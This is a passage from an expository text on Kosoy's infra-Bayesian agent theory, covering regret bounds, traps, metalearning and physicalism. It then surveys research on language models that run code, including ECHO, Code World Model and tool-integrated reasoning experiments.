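Adding the hypothesis "the screen alternates" fixes this case, but there will always be patterns that no hypothesis describes. Incomplete hypotheses give some protection here that classical ones don't. Suppose the screen shows a 1 at every position that is not divisible by a square greater than 1, which is about 61% of positions, and a 0 everywhere else. No finite-state hypothesis describes the whole pattern, but the agent may have the incomplete hypothesis that positions divisible by 4 or 9 always show 0.

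Under this hypothesis, Murphy can show a 1 at two thirds of positions, for a loss of 6.67 points per turn. If the agent pressed the button whenever it saw the square-free pattern, Murphy could produce that pattern instead and inflict a loss of 6.08 + 1 = 7.08. The agent's regret would be 0.41 per turn, so a good regret bound rules this policy out. Matolcsi regards this as the main hope for infra-Bayesian learning, but he doubts we can say which hypotheses would be detailed enough for the real world and still fit in an agent's memory.

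He illustrates the remaining problem with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If the agent benefits enough from events that none of its hypotheses explain, such as finding a coin just as the rain stops, it is already doing better than its guarantee and could touch the stove without violating its regret bound.

One proposed solution adds hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi argues that this fails because the average has to cover some period. If the period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually refute every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on how far ahead the agent plans, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. An agent with such hypotheses might have to spend half its life touching stoves to find out whether stoves turn things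 to gold in the second half.

A bound against Λ would have the same weakness. Suppose the agent receives an unexplained bonus of 1 at the lock every morning. If it stops using its computer when the bonuses begin and walks away each time, it earns 1.3 per morning. That is more than the 0.95 that Λ guarantees, so the agent has no regret against Λ, even though it would have earned 1.95 by running P.

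Kosoy replied that an agent might touch the stove to explore, much as early chemists made useful discoveries by doing things that looked foolish. She also expects a prior that is both rich and practical to exist, partly because deep learning's simple algorithms work in so many domains. She suggested that an agent with a computer could consider more hypotheses by representing them symbolically. This could help with the stove, because the agent could explain more of its good luck and so would have less to waste.

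Matolcsi answered that his agent has already learned that the stove burns, so exploration is not the issue. He found it strange that a change in the weather could remove the guarantee. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound does not rule this out, but said that natural algorithms would touch the stove only if doing so were a good choice under some plausible hypothesis.

She then looked for a stronger requirement, and first proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that is optimal for the true hypothesis and remains optimal when a little noise is added. She withdrew this because two hypotheses can be true at once, one more specific than the other, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit. Only an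 agent that had a perfect model of its environment, and so was never surprised, could be sure of that.

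## Using learned facts about programs to plan

An agent can learn by touching a hot stove because the burn heals. The regret bounds that Kosoy and others have proved for infra-Bayesian agents all concern worlds like this, where the agent can always recover, or worlds where every episode starts afresh. In a world with traps, an agent that tries an action to find out whether it is fatal may die before it can use the answer. No useful regret bound can cover both worlds where an action is fatal and worlds where the same action is the best one available.

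Such an agent can still aim for Bayes-optimality by choosing the plan with the highest expected reward under its prior. That plan may turn out badly, and finding it can take far too much computation.

### Why planning with traps is hard

Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is provably NP-hard in worlds with traps. This holds even with only a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

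Suppose an agent walks once down a corridor with 200 switches and sets each one up or down as it passes. If the door at the far end opens, the agent earns a reward of 1 every day from then on. Otherwise it is locked in and never earns anything. The agent has 1,000 equally likely hypotheses about what opens the door. Each specifies positions for three switches, and under that hypothesis the door opens if at least one of the three is in its specified position.

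Each hypothesis is simple on its own, with about 400 states, because it only has to track how far the agent has walked and whether the door will open. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true could open the door by setting a single switch. An agent that doesn't know has to find which of the 2^200 settings of all 200 switches satisfies the most rules. A random setting satisfies each rule with probability 7/8. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on 7/8 is NP-hard in general, even if some setting satisfies every rule. A light that came on as soon as the door was sure to open wouldn't help, because by then the remaining switches would no longer matter.

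Without the trap, the problem would be trivial. The agent could put every switch up, and if the door stayed shut, walk back and put every switch down. One of these two settings satisfies any rule of this kind.

One of the two ways Kosoy lists to make progress without a computer is to look for the best approximation that a fast algorithm can guarantee, as researchers have done for other NP-hard problems. She thinks a guarantee like this is conceivable for planning, but leaves open whether planning is even harder than the problems in NP, which would make such a guarantee less likely.

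The other, which she calls the "expanding safety envelope", assumes that the agent knows some safe actions from the start. By exploring those, it may discover more safe actions, which it can explore in turn. She compares the agent's performance with that of the best policy that uses only actions the agent could have discovered this way. With a rich prior, however, the agent can never be quite sure that a new action is safe. Kosoy therefore suggests a weaker requirement, which applies only once the agent's beliefs are close to a prior under which it can discover safe actions step by step.

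### Putting the prior inside a program

Kosoy's alternative for a metacognitive agent is to put its beliefs about the world "inside quotation", which means that the designer writes the prior as a program that the agent can run. For the corridor, the program would pick one of the 1,000 rules at random and simulate the switches and the door. The agent then needs only one hypothesis about the outside world, which is that the world is a sample from this program.

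The program's code determines which plan has the highest expected reward, so an agent that doesn't know the best plan is uncertain about the result of a computation. It can investigate by running the program. It can lock itself in the simulated corridor thousands of times and lose only computing time, as long as running programs is harmless.

The definition also covers very broad priors, such as a version of Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. A program can sample from this mixture by picking a program at random and running it. With a complete list of what every program outputs, one could draw the same samples by looking up the outputs instead. A counterpossible is such a list, though usually a false one, so each counterpossible gives its own version of the prior. Combining these versions with the agent's beliefs about counterpossibles gives a joint belief about programs and the world.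 This lets an agent hold and reason about the short hypothesis "the world is a sample from Solomonoff's mixture", even though the mixture's exact probabilities are uncomputable.

So far this is only a definition. Kosoy expects, but has not proved, that an agent with a quoted prior would use what it learned about computations to approximate Bayes-optimal behavior. Quotation also doesn't make it easier to search for a plan. The agent in the corridor can test some switch settings in simulation, but not 2^200 of them, so to do better it has to find structure in the program's predictions.

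### Metalearning and metacontrol

Kosoy later sketched a simplified model of how a metacognitive agent could find and use such structure. The model starts from a prior, ζ, that contains traps. The agent must be able to quickly compute ζ(h), the predictions of ζ after any history h. Any prior over a few small Markov decision processes meets this condition.

The agent treats each ζ(h) as a program. A *metahypothesis* is a hypothesis about these programs, and so about what the prior predicts. In the simplest version, it is a small finite-state machine that reads the history and outputs a credal set for the next observation. The agent has to find a metahypothesis that is true of the prior (*metalearning*) and act well in the world under that metahypothesis (*metacontrol*).

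For example, suppose a rover on a distant moon can dig at a northern site, dig at a southern site, or recharge. One site yields a reward of 1 per day and the other yields 0.5, but the rover doesn't know which is which. The rover's battery lasts for two days of digging. If it starts a third dig without recharging, it freezes and earns nothing from then on. Its prior consists of two long and detailed simulators, which differ only in which site is richer. Both imply that a third dig without recharging is fatal, but the rover can't tell this by looking at the code.

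On the moon itself, the rover could confirm this only by freezing. In simulation, it can try all 27 possible histories of three days. Eight of them consist only of digs, and after each of these the simulators predict a reward of 0 forever. The rover can then guess the following machine and test it on longer random histories:

| State | If it digs | If it recharges |
|---|---|---|
| No digs since recharging | Earns 1 or 0.5, moves to "one dig" | Stays |
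| One dig | Earns 1 or 0.5, moves to "two digs" | Returns to "no digs" |
| Two digs | Freezes | Returns to "no digs" |
| Frozen | Earns 0 | Earns 0 |

Simulated rewards don't count, so the rover can explore during metalearning without giving up earnings. During metacontrol, it has to balance exploring against earning because it still has to find out which site is richer.

Kosoy allows a metahypothesis to leave such questions open by combining several machines with a rule for which actions are safe. An action is safe if it causes no long-term loss under any of the machines. Here there are two machines, one for each possible richer site, and everything is safe except a third dig. The rover can therefore dig at the northern site on the first day and switch if that site yields only 0.5. Over 300 days, a rover that knew everything would dig two days out of every three and earn 200. The rover here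 would earn at most 0.5 less.

The machine is much smaller than the simulators, so planning with it is easy. Kosoy conjectures that there is probably an efficient metalearning algorithm if the machines are small and satisfy suitable assumptions, but she doesn't state all of the assumptions. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she suggests building on automata learning. Suppose the rover wrongly believed that only a fourth dig was fatal. Its plan would fail in simulation, and the history of the failed run would be a counterexample. She assumes that the agent can extract a counterexample whenever a plan earns less than the machine predicted, but it isn't known when this is true.

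### What the rover cannot learn by simulation

The agent can use simulation to learn what its prior implies, but this may not be enough for it to learn what the world is like. Suppose the rover can also cross a frozen lake to a third site, where it can dig every day without recharging and earn 1 each time. Under its prior, the ice holds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the rover sinks. Crossing immediately is worth 0.9 × 300 = 270 on average, compared with about 200 for staying, so the Bayes-optimal plan is to cross.

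About one in ten of the rover's simulated crossings will fail, however many it runs, and it won't learn whether the real ice holds. If it crosses and the ice breaks, it loses the 200 it could have earned by staying. If it stays and the ice would have held, it loses 100. Neither choice has low regret under both hypotheses. Thinking can at best make the rover Bayes-optimal under its prior, which Kosoy considers insufficient by itself. If the designer wrote 0.9 where the evidence supported 0.1, the rover's simulations would closely match the designer's mistaken odds.

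The rover's choice also depends on which metahypothesis it finds. It would cross if it planned with a machine that gives a successful crossing a 90% chance. A coarser machine might leave the result of crossing entirely to Murphy, and a rover that planned with it would stay and earn about 200 points. This coarser metahypothesis is true and makes planning easy, but a rover that follows it earns about 70 points less in expectation than it would by crossing.

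### The opportunistic guarantee

In the simplest version of Kosoy's model, the agent finishes metalearning before it acts in the world. More realistically, it does both in parallel and applies metalearning to its current posterior instead of its original prior. It then only has to consider histories that continue from what has already happened.

Suppose that after 100 days, satellite measurements show that the ice is not too thin. Every crossing the rover simulates now succeeds, so it can find a machine in which crossing is safe. It crosses and earns 200 in the remaining 200 days instead of about 133.

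Kosoy calls this kind of guarantee "opportunistic". If the agent's posterior ever admits a useful metahypothesis, the agent can exploit it from then on. In her sketch, this addresses both problems with traps. The agent replaces an intractable planning problem with an easier one based on a coarser description, and it learns about the physical world whenever that is easy.

The guarantee is much weaker than a regret bound. It doesn't cover the time before a useful metahypothesis becomes available, and as stated it doesn't require the agent to look for evidence that would produce one. If the satellite measured the ice only on request, a rover could meet the guarantee without ever asking. The agent also doesn't have to solve the NP-hard problem. In the corridor, it might discover only that random settings open the door seven times in eight, and it would then only have to do that well.

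### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The rover's prior describes what the rover will observe, as AIXI's hypotheses do. In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory in which hypotheses describe the universe from the outside and the agent has to work out its own place in it. Kosoy told the podcast host Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the starting point for this theory was an agent with a computer.

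She considers hypotheses about observations a poor fit for Occam's razor. The laws of physics may be simple, but the rules for translating particles into camera pixels are extremely complicated. An agent whose hypotheses are about pixels also takes some absurd ideas seriously. If someone throws a towel over its camera, it considers whether the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, because from its point of view that hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the hypothesis that they stay the same.

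In the new theory, a hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over physical states and counterpossibles. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it. By definition, the universe runs a program if physical states would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if program A outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0, and the agent has no other information about A. Kosoy and Appel prove that in cases like this, the probability that the universe runs the program is at least the distance between the two distributions, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The agent expects to see a red room if the universe runs its code with "red room" as the input.

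This definition needs credal sets because, if the agent had a single probability distribution over A's output, the definition would imply that the universe runs practically every program.

The original theory also put a strange restriction on an agent's values. Running more programs could never make the universe worse by those values, so no possible world could be worse than no world at all. Kosoy later found a modification that removes this restriction and renamed the theory "formal computational realism". When she and Appel published the theory, they had proved its basic mathematical properties but no regret bounds.

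### The Simulator, the Learner and the Controller

In a later comment on the theory, Kosoy proposed a definition of what it means for such an agent to learn. It uses the design with a Learner, a Simulator and a Controller, in which all metalearning happens before the agent meets the outside world:

| Part | Phase | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Training | Results from the Simulator | Commands to the Simulator, a program to the Controller |
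| Simulator | Training | Commands to start or stop computations | Their results |
| Controller | Deployment | The Learner's program, observations from the world | Actions in the world |

The Simulator and the Controller are both universal computers, so only the Learner contains a learning algorithm. At every step of training, the Learner can send a command to the Simulator and another piece of the program to the Controller. For the rover, the Learner would discover in training that a third dig is fatal and would write a program that tries both sites.

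The designer gives the agent a class of hypotheses about the outputs of programs and a prior about the physical universe that depends on those outputs. The agent must learn which hypotheses in the class are true. Kosoy expects that with enough computing time it can do this, and that it will then behave nearly Bayes-optimally under the physical prior.

Her learning condition covers versions of the agent trained for every number of steps from 0 to N − 1. For each training length, it uses the difference between the agent's expected loss under a hypothesis and the lowest expected loss the agent could have had by following a different policy at that length only. The average of these differences must be at most ε, a small number that must shrink to zero as N grows. For instance, if the agent's expected loss is 0.25 at every length and the best policy would reduce it to 0.20, then ε must be at least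 0.05.

This limit is tighter if the agent may not exist. Kosoy multiplies ε by the probability, under the hypothesis, that the universe contains at least one copy of the agent that has followed its policy so far. If this probability is 0.01, an ε of 0.05 allows an average difference of 0.0005. Without this factor, an agent could make terrible decisions in universes where it rarely exists, and the average would hardly change.

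ε can also depend on the hypothesis, and Kosoy expects it to be larger for hypotheses that have longer descriptions or take more computing time to test. She doesn't require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt. A hypothesis that gives a time limit for such a program is false, and one that gives no limit could take forever to test.

### Why the Learner has to randomize

The Learner has to test programs on random inputs, because Murphy could exploit a predictable choice. But random tests still mislead it occasionally. Suppose 0.7% of possible sets of tests are misleading. This is a small risk for one agent, but if the universe contains a million copies that draw their tests independently, about 7,000 will be misled. If one misled copy is enough to cause a disaster, randomizing gives almost no protection.

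Kosoy therefore lets the agent substitute a similar policy for its own when its loss is calculated, but adds a penalty equal to the distance between the two policies. In the example, the agent could substitute a policy that never draws a misleading set of tests. That policy is at distance 0.007 from its own, so its score is at most 0.007 worse than if no copy had been misled. She defends this by arguing that the agent should be held responsible for its decisions more than for the exact probabilities with which it makes them.

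The definition also ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator, since an agent that had to worry about them could not experiment freely. The agent is responsible only for copies whose Simulator and Controller work properly, because it couldn't learn from an unreliable computer.

### Why training time counts myopically

Each comparison in the learning condition takes the behavior of less-trained versions as given. Kosoy chose this to avoid traps in training time. Suppose a predictor simulates the agent after one day of training, and offers better-trained versions a valuable deal only if the one-day version would accept a small loss. If the one-day version refuses, no later version can undo the refusal. An agent judged over all training lengths together could therefore suffer an irreversible setback while it still knew very little, and no learning guarantee could cover it.

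Under the myopic condition, the better-trained versions only have to do as well as they can without the deal. The drawback is that the one-day version has no reason to accept the loss, even if it can work out that later versions would benefit. This also affects what the agent does when a mathematical fact replaces a coin toss.

Kosoy offers this definition, with supporting arguments, as a candidate for what an ideal agent should achieve. She has not shown that any algorithm satisfies it.

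### Using what it has learned to learn faster

The agent described so far uses facts about programs to choose actions. Kosoy also wants the agent to use these facts to improve its own learning, which logical induction does not do. She presented a formal version of this idea, *recursive metalearning*, in a 2023 talk and later wrote it up in a forum comment.

For example, suppose an agent wants to predict 50 programs, each of which takes a string of 20 bits and outputs one bit. With no knowledge of their structure, it would have to run each program on all 1,048,576 strings. Now suppose it learns from the first few that each program simply copies one bit of its input. Only 20 possibilities remain for each of the other programs, and five runs are enough to find the right one. (Number the positions from 0 to 19 in binary. In the first run, set each input bit to the first binary digit of its position,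 in the second run to the second digit, and so on. The five outputs spell out the number of the position that the program copies.)

In Kosoy's definition, every hypothesis comes with a prior over its *refinements*, the more specific hypotheses that the agent might learn next. For the hypothesis that each program copies one bit, this prior could give each of the 20 positions equal weight. Each refinement has a prior over its own refinements, so the agent can go on to learn still more specific hypotheses. Each prior must also have a program that represents it, so that the agent can reason about it as it would about any other computation.

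The agent may not know what that program outputs, so it needs a way to believe that whatever prior the program represents is right without first working out what the prior is. This is circular, because the program represents a belief about programs in general, possibly including itself.

Suppose program R outputs either 1 or 0, and each output stands for a belief about R. If R outputs 1, it represents the belief that R outputs 1 with probability 0.6. If it outputs 0, it represents the belief that R outputs 1 with probability 0.3. An agent that thinks R outputs 1 with probability q, and that accepts whatever R represents, should satisfy

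q = 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q).

The only solution is q = 3/7, or about 0.43. Any other value would contradict the belief that the agent claims to accept.

In general, the agent has beliefs about many programs at once, and the program may represent a credal set instead of a single probability. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a consistent solution always exists, which is the only part of the proposal that rests on a theorem. Kakutani's theorem extends Brouwer's, which Garrabrant and colleagues used to find prices, to maps that send each point to a convex set of points. There may be many solutions, but together they form a closed convex set, and therefore a credal set that the agent can use as an ordinary hypothesis.

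With this method, Kosoy gives each hypothesis a companion, which is a quoted claim that the prior over its refinements is right. An agent is recursively metalearning if it has a good enough regret bound for its class of hypotheses, and if every companion is also in the class and is not much more complex than the original. "Not much" could mean at most a polynomial increase. If the polynomial is a square, for example, a 100-bit hypothesis has a companion of at most 10,000 bits.

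The second condition ensures that the regret bound also covers the companions. An agent that learns that the 50 programs each copy one bit must also learn, without vastly more data, to use this fact when it studies the next program. Kosoy has not specified what counts as a good enough regret bound, and nobody has published an algorithm that provably meets both conditions.

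## Language models that run code

Kosoy's metacognitive agent is still a proposal, but language models that write programs, run them and read the results are in wide use. A *language model* is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far, called its *context*. It generates text one token at a time. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. A *tool call* is a request from the model to an outside program, whose output is then added to the context.

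### One tool call

Suppose someone asks a model how many prime numbers below a million end in 7. The model may remember from its training that there are 78,498 primes below a million and that about a quarter of them end in 7. This gives an estimate of about 19,600, but not the exact number, so the model runs a program:

1. The model writes a few lines of Python that count the primes, followed by a marker that ends the code.
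2. The software around the model pauses it and sends the code to an interpreter, a program that runs Python.
3. The interpreter runs the code and prints 19621.
4. The software adds this output to the model's context.
5. The model continues writing and gives the answer.

If the code contains a mistake or runs for too long, an error message enters the context instead, and the model can try again.

Early versions of this loop date from 2022 and 2023. In program-aided prompting, a model wrote its solution to a word problem as a program, and an interpreter ran it to calculate the answer. Toolformer, a 2023 model by Timo Schick and others, learned to insert calls to tools such as a calculator into its own text.

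The model can learn from a result in two ways. The first is to *condition* on the result within the task. Its weights stay the same, but its probabilities for the next token change because the context now contains 19621. The change lasts only as long as the result stays in the context, so a model asked the same question in a new conversation starts again from its estimate.

*Training* changes the weights, so its effects carry over to later tasks. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, there is no success to compare them with, and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty,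 16 attempts will all fail about 44% of the time.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECHO* that this method trains the model only on the tokens it wrote itself. It teaches the model which code to write, but doesn't directly teach it what the code will output. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, updates its beliefs about programs after every run and keeps the updated beliefs.

### Storing facts or looking them up

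*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) compares a model that memorizes facts with one that looks them up. Each fact, such as a person's birthplace, consists of a name, an attribute and a value. The first model must answer from its weights, while the second queries a database and copies the value it receives into its answer.

A counting argument limits how much the first model can memorize. If it has P parameters of b bits each, there are at most 2^(bP) ways to set its weights, and every possible collection of facts needs a different setting. The weights must therefore contain at least as many bits as it takes to write down the facts. In the experiments, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so recording all four facts takes about 31 bits per person. Houliston and colleagues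 cite evidence that language models store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, memorizing the facts about a million people would take at least 15.6 million parameters.

For the second model, they design a transformer, the standard type of language model, with at most eight layers. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not the number of people, so the same weights can answer questions about a database of any length.

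The first result assumes that every combination of values is possible, so the model can't use patterns to store the facts more compactly. The second assumes that the database is correct and that all questions follow a fixed format. It also proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Houliston and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, to see what they would learn. Models without a database needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact to reach 95% recall, roughly twice the theoretical minimum if each parameter stores 2 bits. For models with a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, these models memorized their training database instead of learning to use databases in general, and on new databases they did worse than a model that gives the same answer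 to every question.

In a talk on the same work, Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues (2026) also reported results for existing models with up to 8 billion parameters. Learning to query a database took far fewer training steps than memorizing its contents. The models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell less when they learned to query.

However, no amount of computation would reveal a birthplace, so looking one up does not resolve computational uncertainty. *T1* (2025) has a similar theorem for a task that does involve computation, checking whether a + b = c. With a calculator, a model can do this almost perfectly without storing anything in its weights about the particular sums it saw in training.

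### Solutions within reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, ask which solutions a model can produce only with an interpreter. They start from an earlier theorem that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can never make a model produce a text that had zero probability before training. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every text some probability above zero. Lin and Xu therefore count a solution as available only if its probability is at least some threshold ε.

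Their first proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats the same string if it gets the same input again. Suppose a solution requires the oracle's output for some input. A model with access can ask for it, while a model without access has to guess, so

probability without the tool = probability with the tool × 2^(−m).

For a 40-bit string, the guess succeeds about one time in a trillion. If the model with the tool solves the problem half the time, a 1% threshold includes its solution and excludes the other model's.

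This proof has the same limitation as the one about birthplaces. A random oracle has no source code, so a model without access to it lacks data rather than computing time. Lin and Xu present the oracle as an idealization of functions such as SHA-256, whose output looks random. But SHA-256's code is public, and a model could in principle work through it step by step in writing.

Their second theorem deals with this possibility by limiting the number of tokens. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write in Python. Writing out each check in ten tokens would take 100 million tokens. The models in their experiments could write at most 16,384. For any token limit, there is a problem large enough that the written-out checks no longer fit but the program still does.

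The theorem compares methods rather than answers. A model can't write out the addition of every whole number from 1 to ten million, but it can find the sum with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which Lin and Xu count as a different method. The theorem also doesn't account for how long the interpreter runs. A program that takes 2^100 steps may be only a few lines long, so it counts as feasible under the theorem even though it would never finish in practice.

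Houliston and colleagues prove what a set of weights can store, and Lin and Xu prove which solutions a model could produce. In Lin and Xu's second theorem, a method counts as available even if the model would use it only once in a billion attempts. Neither paper proves a regret bound, which would limit how much reward the model loses, during training or afterwards, compared with the best policy.

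### The same model with and without an interpreter

Lin and Xu tested how often such solutions appear in practice. They gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, access to a Python interpreter and trained it on 10,000 math problems. They compared the trained model with the original, which answered in text alone. Each model made 256 attempts at each of 512 very difficult competition problems, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

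Of the 512 problems, the model with the interpreter solved about 79 (15.4%) that the other model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the other model did solve. It also did better on two sets of problems from the AIME, an American math competition, at every number of attempts up to 256.

Only the model with the interpreter had the additional training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Lin and Xu also trained a model without an interpreter, but didn't use it in this test. Earlier research found that reinforcement learning on text alone tends to improve a model's first attempt, but that the original model catches up and overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. The original model never caught up in this test, which is some reason to credit the interpreter.

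The test also doesn't measure how well a model would do on its own, because someone has to pick the correct answer out of 256. An agent acting in the world often gets only one attempt.

Lin and Xu tested whether the interpreter helps with more than routine calculation. They had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how much each problem depends on routine computation rather than mathematical insight. The interpreter helped most with the routine problems, but even on the most abstract ones the model solved about 9% more with it than without it. In one example, the model worked out from a simple case that a constant was probably √3. It then ran code to check other cases and, when they agreed, looked for a proof. Demski had something like this in mind when he said that an agent should set itself puzzles and learn from them.

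### Learning to predict what programs do

An agent that can predict the result of a program may not need to run it. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, to make such predictions. Most models learn about code from its text, but this one also learned from records of Python programs as they ran.

Suppose a function sets y to x + 1 and returns 2y, and a program calls it with x = 3. The record lists each line with the values of the variables. Here x is 3, then y is 4, and the function returns 8. The model learns to write the rest of the record from the code and the starting point. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes this as learning to simulate execution, with each line of code as an action and the values of the variables as the resulting state.

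The team collected records for more than 120 million functions, along with 3 million sessions in which other language models tried to repair software. They kept the failed sessions because a failed command still shows how a computer responds. They trained the model to predict the computer's responses as well as the commands, but left out a random half of the responses because many were alike. The finished model was right 94.3% of the time on CruxEval Output, a test of predicting what short Python functions return.

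This resembles the beliefs about programs that Kosoy's agent needs, but it provides little of the benefit she hoped for. In her lever example, the agent replaces a slow program with a fast equivalent. Code World Model predicts a program line by line, which takes more computation than running it and sometimes gives the wrong answer. The slow program takes 600 billion steps, while the model can handle about 131,000 tokens at a time. The CodeGen Team hopes to extend the method to a "neural debugger" that jumps to a later line without working through the ones in between, which would be a shortcut if it were reliable. For now, line-by-line prediction is mainly useful when a program can't be run, or as a check on the model's understanding. In one session, the model wrote a solution to a programming problem, predicted its outputs on several inputs, and compared them with the actual results.

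Researchers also use the term "code world model" for a different idea, which is closer to Kosoy's hypotheses. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes systems in which a language model writes a program that simulates its environment. The system keeps the version that best explains past observations, then runs it to plan. Such a program is an explicit hypothesis that one can test or replace. But the system has to write, revise and run many simulators, which takes a lot of computation.

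### Learning from the terminal's replies

Shrivastava and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, added the prediction of results to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their models work in a terminal, where they type commands and read the replies. Under GRPO, a failed attempt teaches a model little, although it may contain dozens of replies that show what each command did. Their method, ECHO, minimizes

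GRPO loss + 0.05 × prediction loss.

The prediction loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the replies the terminal sent. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because the model already calculates these probabilities during training.

They trained three models on 8,770 tasks, such as processing data or repairing a program, once with GRPO alone and once with ECHO. They then tested the models on 100 similar tasks and on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 harder ones:

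| Starting model | Similar tasks, GRPO | Similar tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B with expert examples | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

ECHO clearly improved the first and third models on similar tasks. On TerminalBench-2.0, where each model made five attempts per task, or 445 in total, the first model went from 12 successes to 23 and the third from 23 to 48. The second gained only one, from 34 to 35. It had already been trained on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger model and may have learned much of what ECHO teaches from them.

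To test whether the models had learned how terminals behave, Shrivastava and colleagues had them predict the terminal's output in 2,168 sessions by a different model. For Qwen3-8B, ECHO reduced the average loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks similar to the training tasks, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 75% to 93%. On two sets of less familiar tasks, the loss fell by about 30%. GRPO alone barely changed the loss.

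These results bear on the argument between Kosoy and Demski about whether an agent needs to do more than pursue reward. The models trained with GRPO alone learned to solve many more tasks while hardly improving their predictions, so better prediction wasn't necessary for progress, though it helped. With ECHO, Qwen3-8B took 240 training steps to match the best overall score GRPO reached in 460. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a higher final score with ECHO but didn't peak any sooner.

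In a further experiment, Shrivastava and colleagues continued training their best 8-billion-parameter model without rewards, teaching it only to predict the terminal's replies. Its success rate rose by 10 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 on another set, but fell by 3.9 on a third. The replies often show the model what to do next in the Python tasks, for example through an error message that names the faulty line, but rarely do in the third set. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever point in training had the best score. On all three sets, the researchers also had to discard sessions with badly formed commands, from which the model might have learned mainly what its own mistakes look like.

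Prediction can also interfere with a model's task, since running a program gives an agent no new information if it can already predict the output. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight of the prediction loss from 0.05 to 0.2, some models began to produce sessions with replies that were easy to predict but useless.

### Do models run code when they should?

The value of computation is a standard for deciding when a model should make a tool call. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and each call subtracts 0.02. A model that is 99% sure there are 78,498 primes below a million can raise its expected score by at most 0.01 by making a call, so it should answer from memory. But it has almost no chance of guessing exactly how many of those primes end in 7, so it should run code to count them.

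Language models don't always meet this standard, and some training makes it harder for them. Lin and Xu thought their model ran code too rarely and too late, usually after it had done most of the reasoning in text. On one difficult problem, 4 of its 16 attempts used no code. They trained it to make its first call earlier. After training, the first call came, on average, about 1,000 tokens into the answer instead of about 4,000, and the number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the same difficult problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13.

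Lin and Xu consider this a better way to use the interpreter, but the model's accuracy did not measurably change. The two additional calls per problem were therefore worth about nothing on average, and their net value was negative if we count any time or compute they took. The test had only 30 problems, so it could have missed a gain of a point or two.

ECHO provides indirect evidence of needless calls. On TerminalBench-2.0, Qwen3-8B took 18% fewer turns after training with ECHO than with GRPO, and solved more tasks. At least some of the GRPO-trained model's turns must therefore have been unnecessary. Qwen3-14B, however, took 7% more turns with ECHO.

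Part of the problem is that the usual rewards ignore the number of calls. In both of these experiments, a correct solution earns the same reward however many calls it takes. The designers limit calls in other ways. In its math training, for example, the CodeGen Team allowed four calls per problem and stopped each call after ten seconds. A limit like this rules out a fifth call however useful it would be, and does nothing to discourage useless calls among the first four. Training on final results does have one advantage over the myopic rule. If two runs are useful only together, a successful attempt that contains both will reinforce both.

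An obvious remedy is to subtract a small penalty for each call, but GRPO can magnify the penalty's effect. Suppose four attempts at a problem all succeed, using one, two, three and four calls, and each call costs 0.01. The rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. GRPO subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, giving about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model then learns to avoid the last two solutions, although both are correct and nearly as good as the others. A penalty of 0.0001 would have the same effect, because the division removes the difference in scale.

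Lin and Xu ran into this problem when they first tried to encourage early calls with a bonus, and training collapsed. They solved it by making the adjustment after the division and limiting its size, so that a correct answer always counts in the model's favor. The CodeGen Team leaves out the division for other reasons, but doing so would also keep a penalty at its intended size.

Other ways of discouraging calls also have problems. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) compares several rewards. A model rewarded only for completing tasks made too many calls, and one rewarded only for precise calls left tasks unfinished. A reward that balanced the two gave the best results. Precision is also different from value, since a search for a factor that finds nothing may look wasted but was worth making if a factor would have changed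 the answer. *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024) notes that it is also difficult to teach a model when not to use a tool by showing it only examples of successful use.

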